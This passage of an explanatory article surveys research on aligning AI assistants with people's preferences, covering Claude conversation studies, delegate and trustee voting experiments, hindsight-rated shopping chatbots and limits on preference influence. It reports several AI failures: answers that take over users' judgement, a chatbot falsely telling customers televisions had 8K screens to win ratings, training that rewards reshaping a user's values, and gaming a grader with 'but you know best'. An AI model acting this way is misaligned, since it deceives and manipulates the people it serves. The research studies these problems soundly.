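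Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to the conversation upset. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to return to tell the chatbot.

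Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these kinds of harm got more approval than average. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. But it stayed above average where users had come to believe something false and, in many cases, acted on it.

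The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers used expressions of regret to identify many of these cases, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. The high ratings from people with false beliefs don't have this problem. They count against the hope that later approval will correct hasty approval, because someone who still holds the false belief has no reason to withdraw her approval.

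High approval could also mean that many people simply want to defer to an AI. Sharma and colleagues accept that this may be so, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Ruth might be glad to have the assistant decide how to word a difficult message, and still be glad a year later. Her thumbs up would look the same as one from someone who will regret it within days.

### Stated aims and tested behaviour

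Developers now use training examples generated from written statements of how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, as well as ratings. These documents are evidence of what the companies want, but they don't establish that the models behave that way. Anthropic concedes that no training is completely effective, including training to give balanced advice about relationships.

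Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model whose stated purpose was to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had an AI write 360 conversations in which the user invites the assistant to take over her judgement, for example by asking it to confirm a claim or tell her what to do. They generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger selections. The share of picked answers that took over the user's judgement barely changed in either direction as the selections grew, though it should have fallen if the model favoured answers that left the judgement to the user.

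This preference model was therefore better than the users' ratings suggest, but it gave little protection. The conversations were artificial, and the AI grader was inconsistent. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added something like "but you know best". A model trained to score well with that grader could learn to add the phrase and still decide for people.

### Delegates and trustees

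One alternative to collecting approval is to have the AI work out what would be good for a person in the long run. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from political theory between delegates, who vote as the people they represent would vote, and trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in those people's interests.

The researchers used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. They then prompted four models to act for these voters on two kinds of policy. On some, such as vaccination and fluoride in water, experts largely agree, while others, such as immigration and the minimum wage, are contested. As a delegate, a model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes and a no would be for the voter, from 0 to 100, in the short and the long term. The researchers combined the scores, with w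 as the weight on the short term:

U = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score

In another version, the models scored six five-year periods, and the researchers discounted the later ones.

One of the voters, Maria, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it gave a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term. If w is the weight on the short term, the totals are equal when 55w + 70(1 − w) = 75w + 50(1 − w), which gives w = 0.5. Maria's trustee therefore votes yes if the long term gets more than half the weight, and no if it gets less. Maria is imaginary, so nobody could ask her how much weight the long term should get.

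Trustees that favoured the long term generally moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, they moved towards the position the model took when it had no voter to represent:

| Votes that matched the model's own position on contested policies | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
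| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias. But the models' own positions almost always matched the experts' where the experts agreed. A trustee that simply replaced the voter's opinion with its own would have produced both results, so the improvement may not come from better reasoning about anyone's interests. The smallest model, GPT-4o mini, moved away from the experts on average, mainly because its answers about tariffs and genetically modified food depended on the wording.

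The experiment tested prompts, not training, and no real people said whether they would accept their trustees' votes. But it illustrates what could go wrong if a company trained Ruth's assistant to serve her long-term interests as the model estimates them. If the model tends to favour shares, it may rate them as good for nearly everyone, including people who have thought about the choice and prefer cash.

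### Ratings given with hindsight

Another approach leaves the judgement to the person but delays it until she knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, such as televisions, and the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored the result by what she bought:

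- 0 if she bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the feature she needed
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid

If she needed an 8K screen, paid $1,000 for one and could have had one for $800, the score would be 0.8.

When a chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while its real score fell below zero. In one example, it told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K screens when none did. Another chatbot was trained on ratings given after a simulation of what happened following the purchase was revealed. It admitted that none of the televisions had 8K screens, and its real score rose during training and ended above zero.

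The two kinds of rating differ in whose beliefs about the product, s, determine the expected value:

immediate rating: V = E[U(s; θ)], with s drawn from what the customer believes

hindsight rating: V = E[U(s; θ)], with s drawn from a separate simulation

The chatbot can raise the first value by making the customer too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the second, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her. According to Liang and colleagues, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

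In most of the experiments, a larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings. An online study with real people also found that hindsight training improved both what they got and how satisfied they were. Chatbots trained with hindsight also did better on general tests of truthfulness, while those trained on immediate ratings did worse than they had before the training.

A simulation of Ruth's brother reading her message would be largely guesswork, whereas whether a television has an 8K screen is a matter of fact. The formulas are also limited because they treat what the customer wants, θ, as fixed throughout. Hindsight prevents the chatbot from gaining by misleading her about the product, but not from gaining by changing what she wants.

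### Changing the person who approves

Suppose Ruth believes, on reflection, that she should read fewer angry stories. If the assistant chooses stories that serve this view, she approves of the result 70% of the time. If it instead chooses stories that gradually persuade her that anger is a citizen's duty, she then approves of her angry feed 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for each approval, serving her view earns 0.7 on average and changing it earns 0.9, so training on her approval favours changing her view.

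Nobody has to intend this, and reshaping can be rare at first. Developers commonly penalize a model for departing from its earlier behaviour. Under a standard form of this penalty, with strength λ, the best the model can do is:

new odds of reshaping = old odds × exp((0.9 − 0.7)/λ)

If the assistant reshapes Ruth's view 1% of the time before training, training raises that rate to about 7% when λ is 0.1, 36% when λ is 0.05, and more than 99% when λ is 0.02.

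Asking Ruth later wouldn't help, since she would answer with the reshaped view. Suppose instead that we could ask both the present Ruth and the reshaped Ruth about each policy, including one of leaving her feed alone:

| Share of the time she approves | Leave the feed alone | Serve her present view | Reshape her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is now | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Ruth after reshaping | 50% | 40% | 90% |

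Training compares the 70% with the 90%, although the two figures come from people with different values. If the present Ruth judged all three policies, the one that serves her present view would win easily. But an assistant that always deferred to that view would keep serving it even if she read more widely, came to think that some anger was justified, and gave the view up for good reasons.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, makes this problem explicit by treating a person's preferences as something an AI's actions can change. As *Constructive Alignment* summarizes the main results, every existing training method implicitly favours the preferences a person has at a particular time. Learning from demonstrations favours her early preferences, learning from human feedback favours those she has after the interaction, and recommenders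 favour whatever engages her at the moment.

Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule under which an AI may only do what is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might have. In Ruth's case, the rule forbids reshaping her, because her present self prefers to be left alone (20% against 50%). It also forbids serving her present view, because her reshaped self would prefer to be left alone (40% against 50%), even though that self will never exist unless the assistant creates her. The only option the rule permits is to do nothing.

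*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI will influence people's preferences and proposes limits on that influence. The assistant would try to improve Ruth's well-being within those limits. Her later disapproval of how things went and the conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values would each have to stay below a set level. The assistant could not act in ways expected to make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it was unsure what she wanted, it would keep her options open.

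A further constraint limits influence directly. It compares her preferences under the assistant's policy, π, with those she would have under some baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = distance between her expected preferences at time t under π and under π₀

total influence = Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose Ruth's taste for outrage is scored out of 100. It would stay at 40 under the baseline, but the assistant raises it by one point a month, so the monthly distances are 1, 2, 3 and so on. With B set at 50, the assistant would exceed its limit in the tenth month, when the total reaches 55, even if approval were high.

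An assistant's measured influence depends heavily on the baseline. If Ruth would otherwise use an ordinary feed that raised her taste for outrage by two points a month, an assistant that kept it at 40 would differ from that baseline by two points after one month, four after two, and six after three. By this measure, it would influence her twice as much as an assistant that raised her taste for outrage by one point a month. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right baseline varies, and that comparing against no intervention works badly for problems such as addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may harm them.

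Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss large effects. An assistant that was equally likely to make Ruth ten points angrier or calmer would score zero. The rule about factual beliefs would not stop an assistant from reshaping her by choosing only true stories that infuriate her. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments.

### Norms instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues argue that the target should be norms suited to the AI's role instead of preferences. For a general assistant, those norms are the standards of a good assistant. It would still have to learn what Ruth prefers, much as an accountant has to learn how a client feels about risk, but satisfying those preferences would be only part of doing the job well.

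Their main reason is that preferences can change without becoming better informed. If Ruth drifts into liking outrage, or adapts to a feed that offers little else, her preferences alone don't settle which ones the assistant should serve, but a standard for good assistance might. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer, lets a person's values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests. An assistant that met this standard would not tell Ruth whether to move in with her mother, and it would give her brother's side some weight.

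Tan and colleagues also think that developers already train on norms to some extent, even when they talk about preferences. The people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it themselves. This has a practical advantage in the case of Ruth's feed. Her assistant has spent a year making her fonder of outrage, and a rater who has never used it might recognize what it was doing when Ruth no longer could. But the rater would need to see months of stories, because each evening's selection might look harmless on its own.

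Somebody also has to choose the norms, and Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them. They warn against simply counting votes. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted stories, for example, but the copyright holders could reasonably demand a veto. Raters can also share a blind spot about a minority, just as they can share a weakness for flattery. And people may agree on a norm but disagree about what it means. Nearly everyone would accept that an assistant shouldn't manipulate people, but Tan and colleagues admit it is hard to say which ways of changing someone's values are legitimate.

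There is limited evidence that training on norms works. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested had learned such norms, but it did little to discourage answers that took over people's judgement. Those norms were broad, though, and a more specific one might work better. For example, an assistant could have a rule against trying to change Ruth's values unless she had asked for that change beforehand. To enforce the rule, the company would need a record of what Ruth wanted before the assistant started. Someone other than Ruth, whose values might have changed, would then need to compare that record with what the assistant had shown her since.
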